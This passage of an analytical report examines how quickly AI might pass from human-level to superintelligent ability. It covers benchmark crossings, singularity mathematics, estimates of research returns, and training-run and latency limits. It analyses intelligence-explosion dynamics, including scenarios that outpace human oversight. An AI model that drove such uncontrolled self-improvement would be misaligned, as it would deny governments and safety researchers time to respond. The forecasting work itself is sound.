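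The early dates are rough. The 1957 chess rating, for example, comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Most of the tasks are also games, and going from beginner to champion is a longer stretch than the one that matters for takeoff, which starts at the level of a capable person. Even so, the first program to reach human level in each of these games was not far better than all human players. AISafety.info notes that chess and Go programs took only years to go from matching the best players to being far stronger, which is fast by historical standards but not instant.

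ImageNet suggests the range of human ability can be much narrower in some tasks than in others. AI Impacts accepts that past crossings of this range will be a poorer guide if future progress comes from AI systems improving themselves, since people did the research in all of these cases.

Its other large study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), covers technology in general. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it was worth. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, which they count as a jump of 95 years. In 38 historical trends, they found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, were worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

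About 32% of the trends contained at least one of these very large jumps. This figure is closer to an upper limit than an average, because the researchers had picked trends where they expected to find jumps. Three out of seven promising categories also contained a large jump, and *A prior for technological discontinuities* considers whether this means 32% might be too low. The rate for a single technology would be much lower than three in seven, however, because a category such as robotics includes many technologies.

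Chess programs made no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. That is strong evidence against AI skipping a range of human ability that normally takes forty years to cross. It is much weaker evidence where the range takes three years to cross, as it did for ImageNet, because a three-year jump would be enough and the researchers did not record jumps that small.

### AlphaZero's hours

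AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, appears to contradict all this. It started with random moves, knowing only the rules, and improved by playing against itself. City A.M.'s *Google DeepMind’s “superhuman” artificial intelligence won top-level chess within four hours* quotes the researchers' paper, in which they say AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. It took four hours to learn to beat a leading chess program. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives two hours for shogi and eight for Go.

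A single training run can take a system from below the human range to far above it. But AlphaZero was not the first program to play any of these games at human level, and chess programs had done so for decades. A contributor to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* says that the time that matters runs from the first artificial system at a minimal human level to the first superhuman one, so AlphaZero's hours of training don't count as a crossing. The same person adds that those hours might be more informative about how fast a future system could cross.

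The hours of training also don't include the time researchers spent finding the method. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how programmers failed to write good rules of thumb for Go because the game is too subtle. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero then learned by playing itself, and AlphaZero used one design to do the same in three games. Each program depended on what researchers had learned from the one before. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that after about twenty years of slower improvement, Go programs took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating the world's best.

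The training was quick partly because DeepMind used so many chips. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games while 64 newer ones trained the network. Four hours on 5,000 processors is 20,000 processor-hours, or more than two years on one. Games are unusually well suited to this kind of training because a computer can play them very fast and always determine who won. An AI can't learn research the same way, because nobody can simulate ten million complete research careers overnight and score the results.

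AlphaZero is good evidence that AI can go from human to superhuman level very quickly once people have the right method and a perfect measure of performance. But the first human-level AI would be superintelligent in the same way only if researchers found such a method for nearly all intellectual work before building a weaker system that reached human level.

### The crossings of 2025 and 2026

Some recent crossings took months and involved more general systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Its report *Claude Opus 5* put that model's score at 30.16% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-6 Astra's at 62.7% in September.

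That last figure is the fair one to compare with earlier models' scores, because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used memory-management features OpenAI designed. In six months, AI went about three-fifths of the way up the scale by the standard result, or almost all the way by the other.

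FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs it, had since corrected errors in many of the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43.

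New benchmarks tend to start with low scores because their designers look for things AI can't yet do. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that an AI got right (University of Sydney, 2026). Models that score close to zero on such a test may be just short of the required level, so a rapid rise in scores can reflect a fairly small improvement.

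A test also has a top score. If people can solve every puzzle, a perfect result shows that AI has caught up with them but not how far ahead it is. Hard mathematics problems can measure ability well beyond an ordinary person's, but once a model has solved nearly all of them, a slightly better mathematician and a vastly better one would get almost the same score.

These results rule out the idea that AI must always spend decades in the human range, but they are less informative about work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since 2024, but warns that this may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI agents still failed roughly one attempt in three. A model could score almost perfectly on puzzles and mathematics and still be a poor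 judge of which research project to pursue. Under a strict definition, that model would not yet have reached human level.

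## Can the mathematics of self-improvement bring the time to zero?

Suppose AI researchers run on ordinary computers and need two years to make computers twice as fast. They then think twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum gets ever closer to four years but never passes it. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

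The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who tidied up this toy model a little in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started with a cost of computing that halved every four years. He assumed that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. How soon his equations reached infinity depended on how much people spent. If each year's spending could buy a tenth of the human community's ability at the starting price, they reached infinity after about 11 years. With ten times as much spending they took 4.6 years, and with a tenth as much they took 21.5.

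Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also allowed about ten years before that to go from the first human-level machine to ten thousand of them. By his estimates, going from human level to far beyond it therefore takes about two decades.

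Yudkowsky (1996) argued in a post to the Extropians mailing list that computer power would reach infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. His premise was that computer power doubles every two "subjective" years, or years as the researchers experience them. Robin Hanson had objected that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that a recursive Moore's law (the regular doubling of computer power, applied to the researchers themselves) would grow faster than any such difficulty. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness.

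Hanson had a point, because the series doesn't show how much ability each doubling of speed adds. It also counts all of the first two years as thinking time, but doubling the designers' thinking speed doesn't halve the time it takes to build a chip factory.

Even if we accept the series, the total time is four years, not zero, and the first doubling takes half of it. Only the end looks instantaneous. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast and 34 hours remain. After twenty, they are a million times as fast and two minutes remain. Measuring the takeoff from that point would make it two minutes long, but would leave out the years in which AI had already been speeding up its own development.

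### The growth equation

Recent models use a more general equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

*A* is some measure of AI's ability or efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* sets how strongly growth depends on the current level of *A*.

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If *p* is 2, doubling *A* makes growth four times as fast. The next doubling has to add twice as much, so it takes half as long, as in the four-year series. In general, each doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before, where

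q = 2 / 2^p = 2^−(p−1)

When *p* is above 1, *q* is below 1 and the doublings keep getting shorter. To find when *A* reaches infinity, we rearrange the equation to get the time each small gain takes, dt = dA/(kA^p), and add up those times from the starting level A₀ upwards. The total is

t* = 1 / (k(p−1)A₀^(p−1))

which is a finite number for any *p* above 1. Adding up the doublings gives the same date in a more useful form. If the first doubling takes a time *D*, then

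t* = D + Dq + Dq² + … = D / (1−q)

The table shows what this comes to when the first doubling takes a year.

| Exponent *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.1 | 93% | 14.9 years |
| 1.39 | 76% | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 50% | 2 years |
| 3 | 25% | 1.33 years |
| 5 | 6% | 1.07 years |

Raising *p* makes the later doublings shorter, but the total time never drops below *D*, the time the first doubling takes. An equation can therefore have a finite-time singularity and still describe a process that takes centuries. The total can be close to zero only if the first doubling takes almost no time.

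Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, in which each doubling is shorter than the last but there is no limit to the total time they take. He couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He compares the equation to an exponential model of an animal population, which can fit very well until the animals run out of room.

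### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts recent data into this equation. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It assumes that AI already does all the research.

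They start from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress goes with more researchers, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. When AI does the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because if better software halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. The equation then becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where *c* is a constant. This is the growth equation again, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β.

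They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. That makes *p* 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth 16 days. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

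Chan and colleagues do not continue the sum to its limit, so the results below are not theirs. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after 4.5/(1−0.763), or about 19 months. For the whole process to take one day, the first doubling would have to take about 6 hours, nearly 600 times shorter than the 4.5 months they use.

The same sum shows that the date depends little on where superintelligence is said to begin. If it requires software a thousand times as good as at the start, the model reaches it in 17.7 months. If it requires software a million times as good, the model takes 18.9 months, only about five weeks longer.

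The 4.5-month estimate for the first doubling is less reliable because it comes from a period when people did most of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. The 17-month figure leaves out this sudden increase, which would shorten the first doubling by an amount that depends on how much of the research the AIs could do in parallel.

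The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. In the usual version of the equation, which Ord gives, λ can't exceed 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would disappear. If β fell in the same proportion as λ, there would still be acceleration, but the modelled progress would reach infinity in about 26 months instead of 19.

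### How uncertain the returns are

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times the software doubles in quality when the total amount of research doubles. If *r* is above 1, the larger AI workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

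This *r* is easy to confuse with the exponent *p*, especially because Ord's paper uses *r* for the exponent. They are related by p = 1 + β(r−1), so both cross 1 together, but they usually differ. If β is 0.5 and *r* is 2, for example, *p* is 1.5. In the 17-month calculation, both are about 1.39 only because β is almost exactly 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. If β is about 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the equations reach infinity in almost three years when *r* is 1.2 and in less than ten months when it is 1.9. The 90% intervals for *r* are much wider, running from 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, so in the other two areas the data are compatible with progress that fades.

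Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true value of *r* might differ from the estimates. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If some of the gains did depend on extra chips, *r* would be lower than the historical figure when the stock of chips is fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better software for using tools, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also use the number of published authors to measure the number of researchers, which could make their estimate too high or too low.

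The value of *r* also cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how good software on a given chip can get. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations like this on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they still work when progress is many times faster.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

Another problem with these equations is that they treat researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the absurd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

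Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. He finds that a software intelligence explosion can happen only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost immediately, and the pace then depends on how fast people do the rest. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and nothing can substitute for those tasks, research can go at most ten times as fast, even with the whole staff working on them. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, leaving less computing power for each.

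Tadepalli estimates separate returns for progress in capability and in efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. His central figure for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values for the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and the data behind them are poor.

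A return of 1.07 would still bring acceleration, but only slightly. Replacing 1.39 with 1.07 in the calculation by Chan and colleagues raises the time to infinity from 19 months to about eight years. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure efficiency differently, but it shows how sensitive the date is to the return when the return is close to 1. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of Tadepalli's draws, and his biggest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving today.

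His model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow progress. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, and AI that has taken over the research completely, either of which could speed progress up.

### Which quantity reaches infinity?

All of this depends on what *A* measures. In a post about computer chess, CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, looks at Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, which looks like strongly diminishing returns.

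Ord notes that an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength. Each 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, but the choice between them doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if strength passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm.

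But some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI that answers 99% of questions correctly makes about one mistake in every 100 questions. At 99.9%, it makes about one in every 1,000. At 100%, the average number of questions between mistakes is infinite, yet the AI's score has risen by only another 0.1 percentage points.

Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long they were. It might still learn new things slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computing power. The time horizon could therefore reach infinity on a particular day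 without superintelligence arriving on that day.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation, every gain also feeds back into research instantly, so whatever AI discovers in one minute makes it better at research in the next. In practice, somebody has to build the better system before it can do any work.

Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are usually short enough to ignore. Steps in AI development may last months or years, and Ord shows that ignoring them changes the answer.

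He starts by counting rounds instead of time. If Aₙ is the ability of AI after *n* rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(Aₙ) is the improvement that a system of that ability can make in one round. Each round adds a finite amount, so after any finite number of rounds ability is still finite. This is true however steeply *f* rises. If each round adds the square of current ability, ability grows far faster than an exponential but doesn't reach infinity at round 10, round 100 or any other round.

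Ord then accounts for how long each round takes, writing Tₙ for the generation time of round *n*. If every round takes a month, only twelve happen in a year, and twelve finite gains can't add up to infinity. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains become, and so does any minimum generation time.

If rounds have no minimum length, the total time depends on how quickly they shrink. Suppose the first takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so infinitely many rounds fit into two months. Now suppose they take 1 month, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. About 91,000 of them fit into the first year, and only a finite number are complete by any given date.

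This gives Ord's theorem that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability eventually passes every finite level. If the generation times shrink fast enough, gaining a single point of ability in each generation is sufficient.

### Shrinking doubling times

People often measure progress by doubling time, which mixes up the length of a round with the size of its gain. Ord defines it for round *n* as

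Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

The logarithm counts how many times ability doubled during the round. Suppose every round takes three months, and ability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, then grows 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then about three weeks, then eleven days. Ord's theorem still rules out a singularity as long as no new system takes less than three months to arrive, even though the falling doubling time might suggest that one is near.

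The 17-month calculation leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. By the ninth doubling, software improves twofold every 16 days. Developers could keep up that pace with rounds of about 16 days or less, or with longer rounds that each brought several doublings. If each round needs a three-month training run, each one at that point has to improve the software more than fiftyfold.

A run of growth figures also can't show whether a singularity is coming. Ord imagines ability growing by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating, but there would be no singularity. To know whether one was coming, we would have to know how short the rounds of improvement could eventually get.

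### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord's theorem does not show that takeoff must be slow. Ord illustrates how strict the theorem is with two imaginary processes, and working out their dates shows that a singularity has little to do with speed.

In one process, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a month, and each round multiplies ability by 2 to the power of that ability. This process has no singularity, because the rounds don't shorten fast enough for ability to become infinite in a finite time. But if ability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds, and to a 620-digit number in the fourth. Those four rounds take just over two months.

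In the other, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a month, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to ability. This process does have a singularity, but only after more than eight years. After the first four rounds, ability has risen from 1 to about 3.

So the process that never reaches infinity is by far the more dangerous of the two. Superintelligence requires only a finite level of ability, and a few very large gains may be enough to reach it. A laboratory wouldn't need ever-shorter rounds for that, and the theorem doesn't rule out it happening quickly.

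Ord himself warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the curve kept its shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. This speedup would not make progress infinite, but governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to deal with each advance.

### A floor under the rounds

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make rounds of self-improvement arbitrarily short. AI can redesign some of its surrounding software in seconds, but he expects the gains from this alone to run out quickly. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, and each improves ability by about the same percentage, he expects a curve with four phases, numbered from zero.

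- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates.
- **Phase 2:** the rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Phase 3:** AI runs out of possible improvements, and the curve levels off.

Ord points out that progress in phase 3 might level off much earlier than the limit of what any mind could do, at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

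Suppose, as an invented example, that each round of self-improvement raises ability by 20%. The first round takes six months, and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one week. Without the minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years, and ability would become infinite. With it, rounds shrink to one week after about four years and ten months, when ability is almost 300 times its starting level. At five years, ability is about 1,800 times its starting level and doubling roughly every four weeks.

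The floor prevents the infinity but adds less than a month to the time needed for that 1,800-fold gain. Lowering it from a week to a second would save very little, because the early rounds take up almost all of the five years and are much longer than a week. If the first round took a day instead of six months, and each later round were still 10% shorter than the one before, all the rounds together would take ten days.

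## How long does one round of improvement take, and how short could it get?

A developer can improve an AI system by rewriting the software around the model, by tuning the model further, or by training a new one. These changes take anywhere from seconds to months, so the length of a takeoff depends heavily on which kind it needs.

### From seconds to months

The quickest kind of improvement is rewriting the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep notes. Ord suggests that an AI might design a better one in seconds, but checking that it is better takes longer. If the test consists of tasks that take the AI an hour, the round takes at least an hour, even if a thousand copies attempt the tasks at once.

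Changes to the scaffold can make a big difference, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles showed. But Ord expects the gains to run out, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research and the model inside stays the same. Better notes, for example, help a model that loses track of long tasks much more than one that can't distinguish promising experiments from hopeless ones.

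Tuning changes the model itself, starting from its existing parameters. The smallest jobs take hours. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, gives a range of days to months. Tuning can teach a model skills that no scaffold could supply, but the model needs something to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that human experts can't provide examples of better-than-human work. To improve beyond human level, AI would have to make its own training material, which Forethought expects to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

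Learning by trial and error also takes time, because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. Suppose each attempt takes two hours and training needs 500 updates, each based on fresh attempts. Training then takes at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, however many copies of the model practise at once.

Training a new large model is the slowest of the three. Forethought estimates that it takes about three months, and Chan and colleagues say it can currently take three months or more. A new run can include changes that tuning can't easily make, such as a different network design or a larger model. Training efficiency has recently doubled every 4.5 months. At that pace, three months of software progress makes a run on the same chips about 1.6 times as effective. Past models gained much more than that from one generation to the next, partly because developers also used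 far more computing power.

Ord gives no figures for how much each kind of round can add. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take, especially rounds of initial training and rounds of tuning on tasks with checkable answers.

Forethought expects a developer in a hurry to start with the quickest improvements and move on to slower ones as those run out. Rounds could therefore get longer during a takeoff, whereas they usually get shorter in the equations for an intelligence explosion. For example, a takeoff that needed a hundred one-hour changes to the scaffold, ten week-long rounds of tuning and two 90-day training runs would last about 254 days, including 180 days for the training runs.

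### Why developers train for months

Training does not have to take months. In 2017, researchers trained the original transformer on eight chips in 12 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on around 16,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Developers train for longer because they get a better model from the same chips.

*Frontier Training Runs Will Likely Stop Getting Longer by Around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, Epoch AI, 2025) examines 38 large language models released since 2020 and finds that training runs became about 1.4 times as long each year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer who waited could start with better algorithms and chips. At the current rate, runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

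The nine months come from a simple trade-off. Emberson and Edelman estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. Together, these make each dollar of training about four times as effective each year. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date. If it lasts *d* years, it has to start *d* years earlier, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of 4.05^d. The useful training it provides is therefore proportional to

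d / 4.05^d

This is greatest when *d* is 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. The calculation assumes that developers can't adopt the improvements during a run, but in practice they can add new chips with some engineering effort.

The same formula gives a best run length of about 32 days if AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast while chips improve at the current rate. A laboratory would therefore have a strong reason to abandon nine-month runs during an intelligence explosion, since its methods would be badly out of date by the end of one.

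### Why a training run can't happen all at once

Each update of a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates must happen one after another. In a typical large training run, each update might use a batch of four million tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The steps within each update must also happen in order. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. After the last layer, the training process calculates the adjustments in reverse order, from the last layer to the first.

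Chips can share the work within an update by processing different pieces of text, handling different layers, or splitting the calculation inside a layer. The developers of the language model Falcon-180B divided the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each layer's calculation 8 ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. But the chips have to exchange results before they can continue, and the amount of data to move grows with the number of chips, so eventually they spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

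Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modelled where this happens for three-month runs. With Nvidia's H100 chips and ordinary network links, efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. A developer could still train a larger model in that time by adding chips, but many of them would sit idle. At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, adding chips stops helping because the model needs so many updates that three months is too short to fit the unavoidable delay, or latency, in each one.

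Epoch AI gives a simple formula for this latency wall. Each layer requires two large calculations on the way forward and two on the way back, and each of these involves a delay of about 9 microseconds. For a model with 120 layers, the delays add up to about 4.3 milliseconds per update. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens for every parameter. If *N* is the number of parameters and *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, the shortest possible run is

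(20N / B) × 4 × layers × delay

The table applies this to three sizes of model, with batches of four million tokens. Its last column uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's finding that the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so a run a hundred times as large needs at least ten times as long.

| Parameters | Arithmetic operations | Updates | Shortest possible run | Shortest efficient run |
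|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 million | 6 hours | 1 week |
| 29 trillion | 10²⁹ | 145 million | 1 week | 7 months |
| 400 trillion | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 billion | 3 months | 8 years |

These times are rough estimates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their size limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would change the times by a factor of about three or ten, respectively. Their model also assumes that chips never fail.

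The largest known run in late 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half as many as the smallest run in the table. If latency were the only limit, a run of that size could have finished within hours. It took much longer because chips are expensive. A developer needs about 13 times as many chips to cut a 90-day run to a week, and at least 360 times as many to cut it to six hours.

The serial steps matter more if human-level AI requires a much larger training run. In the 29-trillion-parameter example, training takes at least a week even with unlimited chips.

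Better technology could loosen these limits. Cutting the delays to a tenth would make the shortest possible run ten times shorter, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think hardware like today's may not allow a larger cut. Faster links between chips, already on sale in 2024, would raise the efficient limit for a three-month run to about 10³⁰ operations. By the formula, a run of 10²⁹ operations could then finish efficiently in about one month instead of seven.

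Larger batches would also help, because the model would need fewer updates. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and more text makes that estimate more accurate. Beyond a certain batch size, though, the extra accuracy hardly improves the update. In 2024, Epoch AI found little solid published research on how quickly the largest useful batch size grows with the model. It considered larger batches the most plausible way past the latency wall, and noted that one 2024 estimate of this growth would raise the efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

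### What infinitely fast thinking would save

Suppose a round of improvement consists of 90 days of thinking followed by 90 days of training. If AI researchers think ten times as fast as people, the round falls from 180 days to 99. If they think a thousand times as fast, it takes 90 days and about two hours. Even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the original 180 days, because training would still take 90.

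This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It holds that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part originally took. If thinking makes up a share *p* of the round and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole round becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When *p* is one half, this never reaches 2, however large *s* becomes.

Laboratories can save some time by planning the next model while the current one is training. In the example, they could then release a model every 90 days even if the planning happened at human speed. Infinitely fast thinking would not make releases more frequent, but it would let the newest model, rather than an older one, design its successor on the day it was finished.

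For the round to take a day, training would have to be 90 times faster, even if the thinking took no time. That requires about 6.5 doublings of training efficiency, which would take about 29 months at 4.5 months per doubling. If each doubling took 76% as long as the one before, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, they would take about 16 months.

A developer who used all of those doublings to save time would end up with a model no better than the original. When training becomes twice as efficient, the developer can produce an equally good model in half the time or give a new model twice as much effective training in the same time. An eightfold gain would allow a run half as long with four times as much effective training. Cutting a 90-day run to one day while providing ten times as much effective training would require a 900-fold gain, or almost ten doublings.

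There may be room for that much progress. Forethought guesses that training software could become about a trillion times as efficient (some 40 doublings) before it reaches physical limits, though it calls the figure very uncertain.

Efficiency gains also shorten the serial part of training less than the rest. If a developer trains a smaller model on proportionally less text, a 90-fold cut in computation reduces the number of updates only about 9.5-fold. In the trillion-parameter example, the shortest efficient run falls from a week to about 18 hours, so a one-day run is practical. In the 29-trillion-parameter example with ordinary links, the shortest efficient run falls from seven months to three weeks, and the shortest possible run falls from a week to about 18 hours. The developer could finish in a day, but only by leaving most of the chips idle most of the time.

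### Would retraining block an explosion?

Tom Davidson examined this question in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He presents it as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

He starts with a software intelligence explosion in which better algorithms take effect immediately. His central estimate is that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then adds the need to retrain. For the whole process to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long, so the developer has to use one more doubling to shorten the runs. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

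On this analysis, retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer. The proportional delay is larger when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress without retraining, the extra doubling needed with retraining would make the acceleration take twice as long.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives a larger delay. It starts when a developer has just trained a human-level system in a 100-day run of 10²⁹ operations, and AIs are already improving software about ten times as fast as people do today. Half of the chips go to research and half to training. The table shows how many months pass before the modelled software reaches infinity, which Davidson uses as an end point but doesn't expect to happen.

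| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With a 100-day first run, retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long, because the new training has to outweigh the 100 days the model has already had. In the middle case, which needs three doublings, total effective training has grown by only 60% after 60 days, even though the algorithms improve throughout. By day 100 it is 2.5 times the original amount, and the AI researchers have become correspondingly more productive.

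The two analyses reach different results because their starting assumptions differ. The 20% estimate assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. The spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over suddenly, while training runs are still long. Retraining would therefore delay progress more after a surprise breakthrough than during a gradual transition, but people would have less warning of the breakthrough.

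Emberson and Edelman's data show little sign that developers had begun to shorten their training runs by mid-2025, perhaps because progress had not sped up enough to make shorter runs worthwhile. If long runs remain normal until AI can do all the research, the spreadsheet will be the better guide.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or developers can get large gains without retraining. Even with no retraining, the fastest case in the table takes more than a month. An explosion could finish within days only if software progress started much faster or accelerated much more sharply than he assumes.

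### Updating one model continually

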